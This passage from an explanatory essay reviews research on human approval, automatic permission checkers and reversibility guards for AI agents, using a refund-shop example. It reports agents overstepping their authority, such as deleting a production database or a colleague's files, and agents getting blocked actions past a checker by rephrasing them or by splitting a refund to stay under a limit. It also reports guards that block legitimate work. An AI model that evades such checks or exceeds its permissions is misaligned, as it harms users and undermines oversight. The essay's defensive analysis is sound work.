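As the right-hand column shows, the testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the checker let through. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands as requests accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is called approval fatigue. Some of the drop could have another cause, since the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

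Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want this result. The testers had none of their own code at risk, and developers who did would probably read more carefully. But even if developers caught five times as many of the planted commands as the testers did, they would catch only 68%. A more serious limit is that the planted commands were clearly dangerous, the easiest kind for software to recognise.

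Independent researchers have found a similar decline on real projects. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes written by agents. The reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Their approval of changes written by people fell over the same period, so they weren't becoming more lenient overall. But the agents may have improved in those months, and the researchers had no measure of code quality, so some of the extra trust could have been deserved.

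Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be more careful about approving an agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and about half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without a close look than those who hadn't (70% versus 43%).

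People who tire of approval requests often switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects 290 reports of agents damaging files, and human review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request hadn't shown what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. A shop choosing an approval system therefore has to judge it by how well it works with tired staff who don't read every request.

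Some users who approve fewer steps still supervise the agent. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users let the agent work longer without approving each step, but also interrupt it more often. Interrupting works when an agent is heading in the wrong direction, but it would not have saved PocketOS, whose agent deleted the production database in nine seconds.

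### What the request shows

In some experiments, people do much better than Anthropic's testers did. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an assistant through one simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Those who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages.

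One likely reason is that seven of the day's 18 actions went too far, whereas Anthropic's testers had one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones. Yan also described each action in plain language. Wrong refunds are rare in a well-run shop, so its manager's position is more like that of Anthropic's testers, but the shop can at least decide what to put in the request.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much that matters. In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw rows. A request to refund $300 on the wrong order would look just as normal.

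Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions, using one of four kinds of request:

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
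| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further improvement from the log to the single statement could be due to chance. Even with the best request, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions, and they rated the work as much more demanding than with the short description. Twelve decisions are too few to show whether the benefit would last through a long afternoon of approvals.

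### Plans and single requests

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, usually before it has changed anything. If the refund agent's plan says it will refund the customer's first order because the parcel arrived damaged, a manager who remembers that the damaged parcel was the second one can correct the mistake before the agent acts on it. This fits the view that the dangerous step is often an earlier decision, and suggests that people should check those decisions.

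A plan contains many steps, which gives people more to reject, so the gap doesn't prove that they find more danger in plans. If people objected to 3% of steps, whether in a plan or a permission request, they would reject 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39). People also see fewer plans than permission requests, so they may be less tired of reviewing them. A team that asked for a plan before every small task could lose that advantage.

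People may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different design. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, 54% because it had chosen a poor or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% because of a risky or destructive command.

An agent can also do something that isn't in its approved plan. In He and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-mini still broke the airline's rules after software had checked its plan, and a plan for PocketOS's routine task would probably not have mentioned deleting storage. Researchers could measure how well people catch dangerous steps in plans by showing some testers a dangerous step in a plan and others the same step in a single request, then counting how many in each group notice it.

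### How an automatic permission checker works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Claude Code's checker, a second model that decides whether the user has authorised a tool call. Software allows file reads, searches and edits inside the project without a check, and sends every other call to the checker. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad call, and malicious text in a web page can't reach the checker.

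The check has two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it wants to block, the second stage reasons through the case and may overrule it. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff and on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped:

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
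| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the needless interruptions but lets more harmful actions through. Because the test covered only 52 actions, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had recognised the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

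When the checker blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. This keeps a mistaken block from ending a long task, but it also gives the agent several chances to get a harmful action past the checker in another form. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

This design would suit the refund agent poorly without changes. The manager's answer reaches the agent as the output of request_approval, which this checker doesn't receive, so it couldn't tell an approved refund from a refused one. A guard that reads the approval record could make that distinction.

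### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use by examining sessions from May to June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged, from accounts that allow this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Of these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic checker.

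These are real sessions with real consequences, which the tester study lacked. But users were not randomly assigned to the two modes. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so developers may have chosen manual approval for work where mistakes would do the most damage.

The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones, and missed no serious harm. Serious harm would then occur in 0.063% of all sessions with manual approval and 0.072% of those with the checker, reversing the order. The comparison is consistent with the checker being safer but can't establish it.

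### When nobody has said what is allowed

Checking an action requires knowing what the user permits, and users often don't say. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, meaning only their own files but not saying so. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files as well, and the checker approves.

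The three checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user intended. Claude Code's checker approved the smallest share, but it blocked only 11 of 24 such actions (46%), and it also blocked 19 of 52 actions that the user did want (37%). The difference between the two rates is small enough to be due to chance.

This is much worse than the 89% in Anthropic's study because the task was harder. The commands planted in that study were obviously dangerous, while these were ordinary commands with the wrong target, such as a refund of the right amount on the wrong order. In 132 of the 143 cases, the action broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool's output. Using a stronger model didn't reliably help, since it had no access to the rule either.

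Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request saying what the agent could change. On the same 132 actions, the checkers' miss rates fell to between 8% and 26%, and the checkers blocked fewer of the actions that users wanted. The sentence had an even larger effect on the agents. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks for each product, none of the 384 runs included an action beyond the stated limits. Without the sentence, 91 runs had ended with changes the user hadn't authorised.

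The researchers wrote these sentences from the answer key, so the rules were complete and correct, but a real user's rules might not be. They also used tasks designed to be ambiguous, so the miss rates would probably be lower in ordinary work.

Some of the remaining errors occurred because the checker let reversibility and a lower risk rating override the user's stated limits. In one set of decisions, Codex's checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium-risk, and approved 16 of them. Its reasons for 15 of the 16 mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small.

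An agent can also decide for itself when to ask. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) showed ten models a proposed action and asked what they would do, then gave them the same 48 situations as tasks with tools. All ten asked for permission less often when they had to act. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of cases when judging and 4.2% when acting. Several things differed between the two tests, so the cause is unclear. When the rules were written down, the three models tested followed them with 97% to 100% accuracy.

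Written rules thus seem to help both agents and checkers, but people may not write useful ones. In Yan's experiment, one group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions the assistant asked about. This group blocked only about 40% of all excessive actions (97 of 245), while people who decided every case blocked 59.6%. Yan can't explain why the rules group approved so much. The later participants all went into that group, so the comparison isn't fully random, and nobody had real money or data at stake. The shop is in a better position because its $200 limit and its rule of one refund per order settle the answer in advance.

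### Refusing what can't be undone

POLAR, by Kang and colleagues, blocks any call that it can't find a way to undo, so it needs neither an attentive person nor a second model. For each tool that changes something, a person writes down one or more of five relations:

| Relation | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | Another tool undoes the change | w |
| Bounded reversibility | The change can be undone while some condition holds | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
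| Compensation | A later action makes up for the change, at some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| Irreversible use | The action uses up something that no tool can restore | 0 |
| External side effect | The action reaches someone outside, as an email does | 0 |

Here w is the author's confidence in the entry, with a maximum of 1, and the loss ranges from 0 to just below 1.

When the agent proposes a call, POLAR looks for an action that would reverse it, checking any conditions against the current records. If the agent proposes several calls, the program starts with the last one and works backwards. The result is an inverse sequence, π, whose score is that of its weakest step:

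φ(π) = the lowest φ(u) of any step u in π

POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence of steps for undoing it or if the score is below 0.80. It doesn't test the sequence first, so a passing score means only that someone listed a way to undo the call.

The refund agent has no tool for recovering money, so POLAR would block every refund, even those the manager had approved. Suppose the shop adds a tool that asks the customer to return a payment, and lists it as compensation with w at 0.9 and a loss of 0.10. The refund then scores 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81, and POLAR allows it. If the analyst thinks customers are slightly less likely to return the money and sets the loss at 0.12, the score falls to 0.79 and POLAR blocks the refund. In Kang and colleagues' tests, the compensating actions that passed scored either 0.855 or 0.81, so some real decisions came almost as close to the threshold.

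The send_email call scores 0 because it reaches someone outside. If the agent proposed the refund and the email together, POLAR would block both because the weakest step scores 0. If it proposed them one at a time, the customer would get the $300 but no message explaining it. POLAR's score also doesn't depend on whether a refund is justified, so a refund to the wrong customer scores the same as one to the right customer.

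### What POLAR's tests measured

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on the airline, shop and phone-company tasks of tau2-bench, which Cho and colleagues also used. The test covered six small and medium-sized models, with 150 runs for each combination of model and company, both with and without POLAR. The reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, measures whether the agent completed the task correctly.

| Company | Models that did better with POLAR | Largest gain | Largest loss |
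|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Shop | 1 of 6 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Phone company | 3 of 6 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Average reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations. The two strongest models did worse in five of their six combinations. On the shop's tasks, gpt-oss-120B's reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The tools that POLAR blocked most often there included returns and exchanges, which customers legitimately ask for. Current models make fewer mistakes than any of these six models, so POLAR would probably help them less and could hurt them as much.

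Even the gains may have little to do with reversibility. The researchers repeated the airline test with one of the weaker models and allowed only actions that have an exact inverse. No airline tool has one, so POLAR blocked almost every change. Reward still rose by 0.087, slightly more than the 0.080 with the full system. At least in tasks where the booking should stay as it is, a weak agent can score higher by changing nothing than by making the wrong change.

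Reward also doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevents. Suppose an agent is about to cancel the wrong customer's flight. If POLAR blocks the call and the agent gives up, the task fails, just as it would have without POLAR. The reward is the same even though POLAR prevented a mistaken cancellation. POLAR can also block a correct return, which lowers the reward without preventing any harm. It blocked 1,745 calls in these tests, but nobody labelled which ones would have been harmful. Without those labels, we can't say how much harm POLAR prevents or how many good calls it blocks for each bad one.

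### Missed harm, interruptions and unfinished tasks

Each of these approaches fails in a different way, and putting them on one scale makes the choice easier to see. Suppose the shop's agent attempts 200 refunds a day and two of them are wrong. The table applies error rates from Hossain and colleagues' experiment and from Yang and colleagues' tests of Claude Code's checker:

| Who decides | Wrong refunds paid, out of 2 | Correct refunds stopped, out of 198 | Requests to a person |
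|---|---|---|---|
| A person who sees a short description | 1.1 | 17 | 200 |
| A person who sees the combined effect | 0.5 | 28 | 200 |
| A checker without the shop's rules | 1.1 | 72 | 0 |
| A checker with the rules written out | 0.2 | 4 | 0 |
| Nobody, because software refuses every refund | 0 | 198 | 0 |

These figures are rough because the studies used different tasks and contained far more bad actions than a shop would see. The first two rows probably overstate how well people would do, since they would be looking for only two wrong refunds among 200. At the median times in the experiment, the short requests would take someone 54 minutes a day and the detailed ones nearly two hours.

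The harms in the columns aren't equal either. A wrong refund loses the shop $300, while stopping a correct refund may make a customer wait one day. Refusing every delete_account call, by contrast, wouldn't prevent any refund, since no refund requires that call.

The number of approval requests depends on where the shop puts the stops. If only ten of the 200 refunds are above $200, a guard can enforce the known rules on all 200 and send only those ten to the manager, who then has time to look up each order. The guard has to apply the $200 limit to the total refunded on each order, or an agent could get around it by splitting a $300 refund into two of $150.

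In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate the best moments for an agent to stop and ask the user to check its work. They observed that a user who finds a mistake has to diagnose it, correct it and have the later steps done again. A late check means more steps to redo, but checking too often wastes time on steps that were fine. Their program chooses the checkpoints that minimize the expected total time. In a test with 48 people, these intermediate checks cut the time per task by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them.

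The calculation assumes that someone can redo the work. That is reasonable for a draft, a shopping basket, or the steps before a refund, such as choosing the order. It doesn't hold for issue_refund itself, because the money has gone by the time a later check runs. The check on that call has to come before it, even when this makes the task slower.
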